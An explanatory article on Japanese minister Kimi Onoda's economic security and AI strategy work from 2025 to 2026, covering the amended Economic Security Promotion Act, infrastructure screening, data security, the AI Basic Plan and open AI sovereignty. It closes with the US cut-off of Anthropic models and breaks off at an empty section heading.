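# Kimi Onoda on AI, economic security and technology protection

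## What is Kimi Onoda's job, and what does economic security mean in Japan?

Kimi Onoda is Japan's minister for economic security. Economic security means using economic measures, such as securing supplies and guarding technology, to protect a country's safety and independence. Onoda belongs to the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and has represented Okayama Prefecture in the upper house of parliament since 2016. She took junior posts at the justice ministry in 2020 and the defence ministry in 2022. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi brought her into the cabinet on 21 October 2025, and for nearly eleven months Onoda was also minister for AI strategy. During that time she was responsible both for keeping Japanese technology from leaking abroad and for getting Japan to build and use more AI.

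### Her posts, and what changed in September 2026

Onoda's profile from the Prime Minister's Office, *ONODA Kimi*, lists eight titles for October 2025. Six relate to technology: economic security (which appears twice), AI strategy, science and technology, space, and intellectual property. The other two cover "Cool Japan" (the promotion of Japanese culture abroad) and policy on foreign nationals in Japan.

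Economic security appears twice among her posts because she holds it in both the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates policy across ministries, and the Cabinet Office, which administers particular laws. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office put three laws under the post: the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, a law on protecting and using sensitive economic security information, and a law on surveying how owners use land around important facilities. Takaichi formed a second cabinet on 18 February 2026, and Onoda kept all her posts.

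This combination of posts existed before Onoda took office, so the pairing of AI with security is no sign that Takaichi designed the job around her. Onoda's predecessor, Minoru Kiuchi, held the same technology posts under the previous prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. The Cabinet Office list for April 2024 shows that Takaichi then held economic security, science, space and intellectual property together.

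Onoda's posts made her responsible for several questions about the same technology. If a Japanese company trained an AI model, she had to worry as economic security minister about who supplied its chips and whether a rival could take its know-how. As AI strategy minister she was supposed to get such models built and used, and as science minister she oversaw the national research plan behind them. She covered all three roles in her first press conference, which she reprinted in her newsletter, *国政報告レポート* (2025). She promised stronger supply chains and action against leaks of important technology, described AI as a technology that decides national strength, and said she would push innovation in AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

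Takaichi reshuffled the cabinet on 17 September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers*, Onoda is responsible for economic security, policy on foreign nationals and a new brief for infectious disease crises. The minister for AI strategy is now Toshiharu Furukawa, who is also digital minister. *小野田紀美経済安保相はどんな人か* (2026), a profile on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, correctly reports that Onoda lost science, space and other posts. Mimura (2026), in *第2次高市改造内閣の閣僚名簿*, an article on a security trade site, wrongly says she still handles AI and space policy.

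| Policy field | Until 17 September 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Economic security | Onoda | Onoda |
| AI strategy | Onoda | Furukawa |
| Science, space, intellectual property | Onoda | Furukawa |
| Digital affairs and cybersecurity | Hisashi Matsumoto | Furukawa |
| Industry and trade | Ryosei Akazawa | Akazawa |

Takaichi explained the change at a press conference that evening (Prime Minister's Office, *高市内閣総理大臣記者会見*, 2026). She said she had reviewed ministers' duties so that Onoda could concentrate on economic security and foreign nationals. She said she gave AI strategy to Furukawa because nobody can discuss digital reform of government without AI. Just before announcing that Onoda would stay, she named "establishing data sovereignty" as an example of the further economic security policy Japan needs. Onoda therefore still has a part in AI policy, through data, supplies and technology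 protection, but Furukawa is now responsible for the government's AI Basic Plan. Onoda's remarks about AI strategy carry more authority if she made them before the change.

### Economic security, autonomy and indispensability

Parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022 without defining economic security. The National Security Strategy defined it later that year as protecting national interests such as peace, security and prosperity through economic measures. The Institute of Geoeconomics's *Japan integrated economic security into its new National Security Strategy* traces most of that wording to an LDP recommendation of December 2020.

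That is broad enough to cover both a subsidy for a chip factory and a ban on publishing a patent. The Japan Times (2022) called the concept amorphous and easy to abuse, and worried that it could become a cover for protectionism and a bigger bureaucracy. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of an August 2026 government panel, *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2026), one view among the outside experts was that the agenda had expanded greatly in a few years. It had started with securing important goods and stopping technology leakage, and now included shaping a fair and predictable international economic order. Onoda does not necessarily share this view.

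In practice, Japan's economic security policy relies mostly on two narrower ideas from an LDP study group led by Fumio Kishida, who later became prime minister.

Strategic autonomy means not depending too heavily on other countries for essential goods and technologies. For example, most of the world's advanced logic chips, the processors that run AI systems and phones, come from Taiwan, so a blockade or an earthquake there could stop production lines in Japan. The Japanese government has subsidised a factory that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, partly to reduce that risk.

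Strategic indispensability, the reverse position, means holding technologies or products that other countries cannot easily do without. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits onto silicon. A country that cut Japan off would put its own chip supply at risk.

The two ideas call for different policies. According to the Stimson Center's *Defining Economic Security*, the Japanese government pursues autonomy by trying to identify which technologies will be decisive and funding research in them, so that Japan doesn't become dependent. To make Japan indispensable, it looks for fields where the country is already ahead and tries to keep that lead, partly through tighter control over leaks and transfers. Japan can lose a lead when an engineer leaves and takes the technology along, which is why leakage takes up so much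 of an economic security minister's time.

Indispensability also has a weakness, because other governments want autonomy too. When Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea in 2019, it gave the South Korean government a reason to depend less on Japan, and that government put money into domestic suppliers.

Onoda adopted this vocabulary from her first day. At her first press conference, she said she aimed to secure Japan's autonomy and its "superiority and indispensability", in cooperation with the other ministers concerned.

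### The 2022 Act

The statute's formal English title begins *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security* (2022). The statute has four parts, and Pacific Forum (2025) describes its purpose as ensuring autonomy and indispensability.

The part on critical materials covers goods whose supply the government may support, including semiconductors. A company submits a plan for securing supply to the minister responsible for the industry. According to the outline from Japanese Law Translation, a company with an approved plan can get grants or "two-step loans", in which a public lender funds a bank, which lends to the company. The government can also stockpile a material if this support is not enough.

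The core infrastructure part applies to operators of essential services such as electricity and telecommunications. They must undergo government screening before they use important equipment or outsource its maintenance. The screening is meant to prevent a hostile state from planting a weakness in the equipment or reaching it through a contractor.

A third part supports the development of important technologies by government and business together.

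The last part created secret patents. Patent offices normally publish applications, which is a problem if the invention has military uses. Under the Act, the Japan Patent Office sends applications in specified fields to the Cabinet Office for a second review on security grounds. The government can then hold back publication and restrict the applicant's filings abroad, as the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explains.

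The Act took effect in stages, starting in August 2022 with the parts on critical materials and technology development. It required a review after about three years. Onoda announced in her first press conference that she would prepare the review, and parliament passed the resulting amendment in June 2026.

### The AI law, and who decides what

Japan's AI law is separate and newer. Parliament passed it in 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September that year. Kiuchi's briefing that July, *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (2025), described the government's approach as central coordination, a basic plan, national guidelines, government inquiries, and guidance and advice to businesses. The government aimed to deal with the risks of AI while making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use it.

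The prime minister chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. It approves the draft AI Basic Plan, which then goes to the cabinet for a final decision. Below it is a council of officials under the AI strategy minister. The Cabinet Office's founding document for that council, *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025), lists a National Security Secretariat official and the Cabinet Office's director-general for economic security as members. Until September 2026, Onoda chaired the council as AI minister, and one of its members also reported to her in her other role, economic security minister. Since the reshuffle, AI and economic security officials still meet on the council but work under different ministers.

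The Headquarters also has an expert panel, which gives outside advice on carrying out the plan and following it up but does not make decisions. According to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), a report on the panel's October 2026 meeting, working groups under the panel are looking at indicators for the plan and at possible changes to the AI law, because misuse or unexpected behaviour of powerful AI could endanger lives. One panel member, Akiko Murakami, heads Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), the public body that works on evaluating AI safety. She asked the government to give its cross-ministry coordinating body effective authority, which suggests she does not think it has enough now.

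Onoda's own authority is limited in the same way, because much of what people associate with economic security belongs to other ministers. Akazawa, at METI, runs the large chip subsidies and export controls. Even under the Economic Security Promotion Act, he approves the supply plans for semiconductors, because the Act gives that power to the minister in charge of the industry. Since September he has also been responsible for spreading AI through the economy. Onoda has never been in charge of cybersecurity. Matsumoto was responsible for it in April (Cabinet Secretariat, 2026), and Furukawa is now.

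She can convene ministries and coordinate their work. On 11 June 2026, for example, she held a meeting of senior officials from 16 ministries and agencies, which the Cabinet Secretariat reported in *「第６回経済安全保障重点課題検討会議」の開催（結果）* (2026). They discussed how to widen the range of scenarios they use when checking important goods and infrastructure for risks. She is also in charge of the legislation, which gives her a good deal of influence over what other ministers may do. But when she talks about chip factories or export licences, other ministers usually control the budget or make the decision.

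### What kind of record she has left

Her answers in parliament are the largest source. As of 20 November 2026, 日本時事新聞 had counted 483 answers in the official proceedings that she gave as a minister between 7 November 2025 and 30 October 2026. Nearly half, 233, came in the lower house's cabinet committee, with 89 in the upper house's cabinet committee and 83 in the upper house's special committee on digital society and AI. The total covers all her subjects, including foreign nationals and land, and counts a one-line reply the same as a long one, so it doesn't show how much she has said about AI. The transcripts are complete, however, and include the questions. Officials draft many ministerial answers in advance, so a reply to an unplanned follow-up is often more revealing than the opening reply.

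Press conferences and speeches also give her actual words, but the prepared parts state government policy. In her first remarks on AI, for example, she said that Japan had to launch a "counteroffensive" as the global race to develop AI intensified, and she promised the necessary support measures and institutional responses. Ishiba, then prime minister, had used almost the same language on 12 September 2025, according to *人工知能戦略本部（第１回）議事概要* (2025), the Cabinet Office's summary of the Headquarters' first meeting. Both the prime minister and the AI minister had changed by the time Onoda spoke, so her remarks are good evidence of what the government wanted in autumn 2025 but only weak evidence of her own views.

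Meeting minutes need the most care. Most of those the government publishes are summaries, and in the Headquarters' minutes each contribution ends with a formula meaning roughly "remarks to this effect". Some minutes, such as those of the August 2026 panel, list opinions without saying which expert gave them. The meetings can also be very short. On 10 July 2026 the Headquarters took ten minutes to hear Onoda introduce the revised AI Basic Plan, approve the draft unchanged and listen to other ministers' statements, so the real argument must have happened earlier and elsewhere. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略本部（第５回）議事概要* (2026) records a warning from Yoshimasa Hayashi, then minister for internal affairs and communications, about relying too much on foreign generative AI, although it sounds like something an economic security minister would say.

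## How does she want to protect supply chains, technology, data and infrastructure?

At her first press conference, Onoda named three economic security priorities besides supply chains and technology leakage, according to her newsletter. She wanted closer work with allies and like-minded countries, checks of the risks industries face, and a stronger think tank for economic security. She discussed AI in other parts of the press conference.

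Since then, much of what she has said about economic security has concerned the review of the 2022 Act. She did not mention AI in these statements until spring 2026.

| Date | Occasion | Main subject | Does she mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First press conference | Priorities | Only under AI strategy and science |
| 15 December 2025 | Video for a Tokyo forum | Healthcare, think tank | No |
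| 16 and 30 January 2026 | Expert council | Preparing the amendment | No |
| 28 April 2026 | Lower house | Data security | Yes |
| 13 May 2026 | Lower house committee | Dealing with infrastructure companies | No |
| 15 May 2026 | Lower house committee | Cyberattacks, further review | Yes |
| 15 May 2026 | Lower house committee | Think tank, overseas projects | No |
| 2 June 2026 | Upper house committee | Risk checks, limits on regulation | No |
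| 25 June 2026 | Expert council | Next steps | Yes, briefly |
| 4 November 2026 | Symposium speech | Work with business, support for services | Not in the press report |

Where AI comes up, it is mostly as a reason for more protection, in large part because of legislators. Committees in both houses passed resolutions asking the government to strengthen defences against AI-driven cyberattacks, citing Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example.

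### From review to law

Takaichi ordered work on the amendment on 7 November 2025, and a council of outside experts worked on it for the next three months. On 16 January, Onoda told the council that her schedule had kept her from sitting through its meetings, but that she had read all the minutes and taken briefings from officials, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's record, *「経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議」（第14回）議事要旨* (2026). She promised to base the bill on the experts' outline. On 10 February, she received their final proposals and told the council's chair that the cabinet aimed to submit a bill in the coming session, as MLex's *Japan to amend Economic Security Promotion Act to address emerging risks* (2026) reported.

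The cabinet approved the bill on 19 March. Parliament passed it on 10 June and the government promulgated it a week later. The Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the debate records one change, a clause added by the lower house requiring the government to examine "promptly" what further measures it needs to prevent economic activity from endangering national security. Onoda accepted the clause on 15 May, citing the Middle East, the progress of AI and the importance of data security, but she declined to say what the new measures might be.

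On 25 June, two weeks after the bill passed, she told the experts that the new law did not complete the work on economic security, because conditions had changed even since their January proposals. She cited the situation in the Middle East and the advance of AI (*「経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議」（第16回）議事要旨* (2026)).

### Goods, and the services that deliver them

The original Act let the government support the supply of a critical material if Japan depended on foreign suppliers and might lose them. By January 2026 there were 16 such materials, and the government had approved 135 company plans to secure them. Only six were for critical minerals. Officials told the council that mineral projects usually involve mines abroad and foreign partners, so they take longer to arrange.

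Under the Act's old wording, the government could not designate a material just because Japan relied on foreign companies for a related service. For example, Japan might make its own optical cable but rely on foreign companies to lay it on the seabed. The Cabinet Secretariat's paper on the proposed change gives laying, launching and special transport as examples of such services. The June law lets the government designate materials in such cases, as the Cabinet Office's July outline confirms.

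Onoda used satellite launches as her example in a speech on 4 November 2026. She said the government would support such services from upstream to downstream so that Japan keeps a key position in international supply chains, according to *Japan Minister Seeks Public-Private Economic Security Collaboration* (2026), a Jiji Press report. Supporting launch services makes sense because a country that builds satellites but has to wait for someone else's rocket is only partly autonomous. But one expert warned on 30 January that if the government backs a particular way of delivering a good, companies may stop looking for better ones (*「経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議」（第15回）議事要旨* (2026)).

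On 2 June, she explained how the risk checks she promised in October 2025 begin. The ministry that oversees a product starts the check, because it follows supply and demand daily, but the Cabinet Secretariat and Cabinet Office, where she holds her posts, can also put a product forward. She said that some materials now on the list were added this way, without naming them, and that it was her responsibility to lead. A council member later thanked her for the answer, because risks tend to stay hidden when several ministries share responsibility for a product.

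The June law also created support for overseas projects that matter to economic security but may not be profitable. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation can agree to bear losses before other investors do. Officials gave ports, satellite communications and data centres as possible examples. Onoda told parliament that guidelines would set out how the government chooses projects, and an official ruled out businesses that expect permanent losses.

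### How infrastructure screening works

In a video message to a forum in Tokyo on 15 December 2025, Onoda said the government was considering adding healthcare to core infrastructure (METI's *Tokyo Economic Security Forum* (2025)). The health ministry had already presented the idea to an advisory panel on 19 September, a month before she took office. The law now covers certain hospitals, as well as the digital work of the public body that runs Japan's medical information platform and processes payment claims.

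Healthcare joins 15 sectors already under the system, including electricity, gas and water. The screening has five steps:

1. The ministry responsible for a sector designates the operators that must take part.
2. A designated operator files a plan before it installs important equipment or hands the equipment's maintenance or operation to another company. It can consult the ministry beforehand, but doesn't have to.
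3. The ministry examines whether anyone outside Japan could use the equipment to disrupt the service. Under the Act the operator normally waits 30 days, and the ministry can extend this to four months.
4. If the ministry finds too much risk, it recommends that the operator change or drop the plan. It can issue an order if the operator refuses without good reason.
5. The ministry can also make recommendations after installation if circumstances change.

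The Cabinet Office's assessment of the new rules mentions the risks of hidden functions in equipment and of someone passing on information about a device's weaknesses without the operator's consent.

Suppose a large university hospital wants a new patient record system with an AI feature that summarises doctors' notes. A Japanese company sells the system, a foreign company runs the AI model in its cloud, and a subcontractor maintains the software remotely. The hospital has to file a plan only if the health ministry has designated it and has put record systems on the list of important equipment. The ministry would then ask who supplies each significant component and who can get into the system from outside. It might recommend tighter limits on remote access, or a way to reach the records when the cloud is down. The screening is about outside interference, so it would not test whether the AI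 summarises the notes correctly.

The hospital could not avoid the process by building the record system itself. The amendment requires a filing even when an operator supplies its own equipment, if some components come from another company. The AI feature could be such a component.

Few hospitals will face this at first. A health ministry official told parliament on 13 May that the ministry has advanced-care hospitals in mind. It plans to designate at least one in each region when the change takes effect, and at least one in each prefecture within about three years. The law takes effect in stages, and the outline of the bill allowed up to 18 months after promulgation for the last stage, which would mean by December 2027. One expert feared that hospitals in financial trouble would drop out without support, and the upper house committee asked the government to consider more help for the weakest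 hospitals.

An AI system also changes after a hospital has bought it. One member of the expert council pointed out in June that generative AI models change version almost every month, so a check before installation covers only the version available at the time. Onoda's answer of 15 May is relevant, although it concerned attackers' use of AI rather than AI inside the equipment. She said the Cabinet Office would receive information about weaknesses in software and equipment from the National Cybersecurity Office and use it in screening. The government would also make recommendations to operators after installation where necessary. She added that screening was not enough by itself and had to be combined with the rules for each industry and a separate law on cyber defence. This is her most specific statement on AI and infrastructure, but the approach it describes depends heavily on the National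 Cybersecurity Office, which she doesn't run.

### A think tank, or two

Onoda told the December forum that the government needed faster analysis and was considering a think tank inside the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), a public research body. The think tank would combine expertise in diplomacy, intelligence, defence, economics and technology, and answer government requests at short notice. The June law gave RIETI this task, with the Cabinet Secretariat directing the work.

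The Cabinet Office was meanwhile preparing a second body, provisionally called the Important Technology Strategy Research Institute, as a private foundation that would deal only with technology and work with universities. The experts did not like having two bodies. One said on 16 January that the council would look foolish if it accepted two organisations before either existed, and that when bureaucrats promise to merge things "in the future" they mean never. Two weeks later, officials agreed to strengthen the proposals so that they called for merging the bodies themselves, not just their "functions".

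Onoda defended the split in parliament on 15 May, arguing that the two had different roles and that each could get on with its own. But she acknowledged the experts' concern about spreading people and money too thinly, and said, without giving a date, that the government would promptly consider a merger once it had seen both at work.

### Keidanren's case for narrow rules

Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, wants rules that fit the way companies work and don't restrict them too much. Its chairman, Yoshinobu Tsutsui, used the phrase "small yard, high fence" at the December forum, meaning that the government should guard a few things strictly and leave the rest alone. He was fairly content with the laws so far, which he thought generally reflected business opinion. He also said nobody can decide in advance which areas belong to economic security, so government and business have to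 discuss each issue as it comes up.

Onoda has answered Keidanren only indirectly, in remarks to legislators. On 2 June she pointed to Article 5 of the Act, which limits regulation. She said that people and companies should be free in their economic activity as a rule, and that the government should regulate only as far as necessary. On 13 May she said that the state must not impose burdens on infrastructure companies one-sidedly, and listed the consultation desks, surveys and simpler procedures meant to prevent that. She also thanked Keidanren's Ichiro Hara, a member of the expert council, for testifying on the bill.

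So she agrees with Keidanren in principle that economic security measures should be narrow. But their scope has grown to include a sixteenth infrastructure sector and support for services as well as goods. Whether it stays narrow will depend mostly on details that ministries have yet to settle, such as which hospital equipment they list.

Not all businesses want as little regulation as possible. At the June meeting, one member cited Onoda's answer on Article 5 and asked the government never to abandon that principle, but added that some executives would welcome clearer rules. A company facing conflicting demands from two governments can defend its actions better if Japanese law required them. Another member had heard companies ask the government to tell them when a deal is unacceptable, because a request to "handle it well" gives them no clear instruction to cite. Narrow rules can still be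 clear, so these comments don't refute Keidanren's position, but they are a reason not to rely on informal guidance.

In her November speech, Onoda called for government and business to look for weaknesses together continuously. The June law provides for a public-private council where they can do this, and its members have a legal duty of confidentiality. The experts had doubts about it. One had tried to bring the heads of large companies together with academics and officials but found little enthusiasm, and some said they no longer expected anything from the state.

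### Technology leakage, clearances and foreign investment

Technology leakage was near the top of Onoda's list in October 2025, but she did not return to it in her remarks to the expert council in January and June. It is also absent from the answers that the Cabinet Secretariat selected from the debate on the bill, though that selection leaves out her answers on other subjects, so she may well have said more elsewhere in parliament. The subject is urgent. CISTEC's *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2025), a review by a Japanese centre on export controls, explains that the government can tighten controls on goods when it discovers a military use, but has much less control over technology once a company has transferred it.

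She does not discuss research security, the protection of universities and laboratories from foreign exploitation, in these remarks and answers. The council discussed it on 30 January, but in a report by one of its members.

She has said slightly more about security clearances, the background checks people must pass before they can see sensitive government information. At her first press conference she promised to "steadily" run the clearance law, which had taken effect in May 2025. This general commitment does not mention AI. In June, one of the experts argued that stronger government clouds and AI-run defences would make clearances necessary for every government employee, and that the government did not seem at all ready.

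Foreign investment screening comes under a different law, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. An advisory council proposed changes to it on 7 January 2026, according to the law firm 大江橋法律事務所 (2026), and a new screening committee began work on 29 June. Onoda does not discuss either in her remarks to the expert council or in the selected answers on the bill.

### Data in the cloud

She connects AI and economic security most directly when she discusses data. She told the lower house on 28 April that generative AI and other technologies were turning all kinds of personal and company information into digital data, and that Japan had to protect whatever matters for national security. She said the experts wanted the government to consider protection for sensitive personal data and measures for companies that run data centres and cloud services. She did not single out foreign companies or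 say whether the measures would cover AI services, and she promised only further study.

She had reason to be careful, because the experts agreed that data security mattered but not on how far to regulate. One compared data theft to burglary and said that telling companies to lock their doors doesn't help much against a thief who has come for something in particular, so the government should first tell them who is after which data. Another said that genome data leaves Japan through contractors and ends up training AI abroad, but also that Japan lacks the resources for AI drug discovery and has to send data overseas for this. A strict ban on sending data abroad could therefore protect it but hold back the research that needs it.

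The June law left data rules for later. At the council's meeting on 25 June, officials cited data security as an example of the issues the government must now review at once under the clause the lower house added.

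## Why does she treat AI investment at home as a matter of national security?

Onoda argues for investment on the grounds that AI determines how strong a country is. She says that how well Japan uses AI affects its economy, defence and technology, so government and business must invest in it together. She developed this argument between October 2025 and June 2026, at her first press conference and at four meetings of the AI Strategy Headquarters' expert panel.

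### How she built the argument

According to her newsletter, the "counteroffensive" she called for at the press conference was for Japan to first use AI and then innovate with it. She said the country needed AI to solve social problems and make its industry more competitive, but she did not mention defence in this part of her remarks.

According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, she told the panel on 4 November 2025 that AI was a strategic field. She wanted to draw public and private money into "trustworthy AI", the government's term for AI that is safe, secure and reliable enough for wide use. She said this was exactly the crisis-management investment that the Takaichi government was promoting, meaning public and private investment that reduces national risks and drives growth.

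A month later, on 5 December, the panel discussed the draft of the first AI Basic Plan. According to the minutes, Onoda called the plan only a starting point and said the members still had to discuss what an industrial structure built around AI would look like and what skilled people it would need. The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December. According to an English summary by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the government used the plan to link AI directly to industrial competitiveness and national security, and acknowledged that Japan was slow to use AI and invest in it.

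By 9 April 2026 the panel was already working on a revision. According to the April minutes, Onoda reported that ministries were working out the details of public and private investment in vertical AI and physical AI. Developers build vertical AI for a single field, such as manufacturing or medicine, using that field's data and know-how. Physical AI controls robots and other machines.

She made her fullest case on 26 June. According to the summary minutes, she told the panel that how Japan uses AI in society directly affects its economic, defence and technological strength, so government and business must invest together. The revised AI Basic Plan contains almost the same sentence about agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves), so the argument is also the government's.

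This argument supports using AI in Japan, but not necessarily building it there, because Japan could buy AI from American companies. Onoda's case for investment at home also depends on the premise that relying on foreign suppliers is dangerous. She said little about that to the panel, but the plan covers it under the heading of AI sovereignty.

### Is Japan behind?

On 4 November, two panel members objected to the word "counteroffensive", which implies that Japan has been losing. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo said people abroad could misunderstand it and preferred to speak of trustworthy AI. Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre that supports international AI experts, said the word made Japan look like a country trying to catch up. She pointed out that governments in the Global South were interested in Japan as a model different from both the United States and Europe.

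Onoda's closing remarks that day addressed several of the members' other points, including farming and the psychological risks of AI, but not this one. Takaichi used the word again on 19 December, according to the Headquarters' minutes. The English translation of the revised plan uses the milder phrase "recovery push".

Some evidence supports Onoda. In a 2024 survey cited in the Cabinet Office's July 2026 slides on AI policy, 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 69% in the United States and 81% in China. Among companies, 55% used it at work in Japan and 91% in the United States. The slides also cite Microsoft's estimates for early 2026, which put Japan at 22.5%, the United States at 31.3% and China at 16.4%. Japan ranked 48th in the world but had the third-fastest growth. The two sets of figures differ so much for China that an exact ranking means little, but Japan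 is behind the United States in both.

### Why she counts safety work as part of the investment case

Onoda treats safety as compatible with AI investment. In November she called the AI Basic Plan and its accompanying guidelines the key to easing public anxiety about AI and so getting more people to use it. She also wanted to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) faster, because she thought innovation based on trustworthy AI needed better safety and security.

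Onoda and AISI's head, Akiko Murakami, had just sat in on Anthropic's courtesy call to Takaichi. Onoda told the panel that, at the meeting, she had welcomed a memorandum of cooperation between Anthropic and AISI. The memorandum made a foreign developer of advanced AI a partner in Japan's safety work.

Murakami told the panel in November that AISI had fewer staff than its British counterpart, and in December that it should aim to double in size. On 19 December Takaichi instructed Onoda and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to work towards 200 people, about the British level. In April Onoda listed the expansion among the work under way, but the minutes give no headcount. The revised plan gives AISI the additional tasks of testing highly capable models for threats to national security and collecting information on AI incidents and weaknesses from abroad.

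Public anxiety probably does little to keep individuals in Japan from using AI. In the survey on the Cabinet Office's slides, 40% of Japanese non-users said they had no need for generative AI and 39% said they did not know how to use it. Far fewer chose any other reason, including worries about leaks and safety. Onoda's argument that anxiety holds back AI use is stronger for companies. Shinichi Yamaguchi, a panel member who studies the information society, said in April that vague fears about data leaks and the law had become the main obstacle for them. In June, the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka told the panel that Japanese companies were holding back from AI agents because nobody knew who would be responsible when one caused harm.

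That makes the law itself relevant to investment. On 26 June Onoda promised to review AI rules, including the 2025 AI law, "proactively and continuously", and to join international discussions on governing highly capable AI. She did not say what she wanted to change. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor on the panel, welcomed the same commitment in the draft plan but warned that turning it into specific measures would be complicated. The panel's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, announced a new working group on AI rules at the same meeting. By 22 October the review was also on the agenda of a council under the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理*. Onoda was no longer AI minister by then.

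### Open AI sovereignty

The cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July 2026. MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) identifies avoiding dependence on particular vendors or countries as one of the plan's main aims. The official translation, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), defines open AI sovereignty as securing strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability within the "AI ecosystem", the whole chain of things that AI needs. The same two ideas underlie Japan's economic security policy. In practice, open AI sovereignty means that Japan can choose and run trustworthy AI whenever it needs to, without depending too much on one country or company.

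The word "open" matters because "sovereign AI" often means a country's own models, trained and run at home, whereas the revised plan allows for foreign models and for dividing up work with friendly countries. The governing Liberal Democratic Party had argued for the change in May, in a section of its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) titled "From 'Sovereign AI' to 'AI Sovereignty'".

The government's own AI service, GENNAI, is meant to show how this works. It is available to 180,000 government employees, and the government wants to avoid relying too heavily on any one supplier or model to run it. If one model became unavailable, staff could continue with another.

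Models are only one part of the chain, however. A ministry's AI assistant needs a model, the model needs a data centre, and the data centre needs chips, electricity and a network. Losing any of these stops the service, so the plan treats them as one system, "from minerals to software". It also names a lead ministry for each kind of work:

| Part of the system | What the government plans | Lead |
|---|---|---|
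| Chips | Research on advanced AI semiconductors | METI |
| Computing | A successor to the Fugaku supercomputer and more shared capacity | Education and science ministry |
| Data centres and networks | New data centres, efficient power links, all-optical networks | Communications ministry |
| Data | New datasets that different systems can share | Cabinet Office |
| Models | Trustworthy AI based on Japanese culture and customs | Cabinet Office |
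| Applications | Vertical AI, with a strategy for each field | Cabinet Office |

As AI minister, Onoda worked through the Cabinet Office, so she led on data, models and applications. Other ministries led on hardware, which may be the tightest constraint. Kunihiro Tanaka, who runs the cloud company Sakura Internet, told the panel in April that chips, power and computing capacity were short worldwide and that new data centres were causing disputes with residents. His company would gain from public spending on computing, but the shortage affects its competitors too. Onoda did not mention the shortage in her closing remarks that day.

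Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, made the main objection to the plan's ambition. He said on 26 June that Japan could not realistically do everything itself and had to separate what it must secure at home from what it can leave to allies. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony had made a similar point in December, saying that Japan would not suddenly produce a company like the American technology giants, so it should work with other countries on open models that anyone can use.

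The revised plan partly meets them. It accepts a division of labour with friendly countries and concentrates efforts to strengthen autonomy on strategic areas such as government, defence and critical infrastructure. But it does not distinguish the parts of the system Japan must hold from those it can do without. Experts are still pushing for wide coverage, and at Kihara's council in October they asked for sovereignty at each of five layers of AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026).

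### When the United States cut off two models

While Onoda was finishing the revision, a US order tested Japan's dependence on foreign AI. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), he feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit them. The order required US approval before any foreign national used the models (Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026), so it also covered people from allied countries such as Japan. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

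Japan was affected despite having agreed with the US to cooperate on AI and other technologies. Onoda had signed the memorandum, the US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, on 28 October 2025, a week after taking office.

Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama asked the United States to explain the suspension, EFE reported in *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). Her ministry had a direct interest. At her press conference on 16 June, a reporter said the Japanese government and some financial institutions had been able to use Mythos (Japan's Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026)).

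Onoda spoke to the panel in more general terms on 26 June, saying that AI technology and the international situation around highly capable AI were changing far faster than expected. She did not name Anthropic or the export controls there, though she may have done so elsewhere. Four days earlier she had announced the draft revision at a press conference, according to J-CAST ニュース's *小野田大臣会見でまた珍事 「1社1問」無視の連続質問に「オウム返し」で反応* (2026). The government wrote that draft with Claude Mythos in mind, but as an example of AI that attackers could misuse. It promised more cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026).

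Two panel members spoke more directly about the danger of losing access. Kitano asked the government to consider the security risk of an AI embargo. Ren Ito, co-founder of the Tokyo AI company Sakana AI, argued that Japan could deter a cut-off by learning to use many models from different countries and companies. If Japan could switch quickly to another model, a foreign government would gain little by blocking one. He added that Japan did not need to make everything itself.

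Ito's company develops AI models, so it would benefit if the government used more suppliers. His argument is still good, but it has two limits. Using several models from American companies offers little protection if one order from Washington can block them all. A replacement also has to be good enough for the task, and in cyber defence a weaker model may miss the flaw that an attacker finds. Ito recognised this problem and asked public bodies to advise companies on how capable a model each field needs. The National Cybersecurity Office told the same meeting that it was already using several models to look for weaknesses in important government systems.

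### Vertical AI and the skills of the workplace

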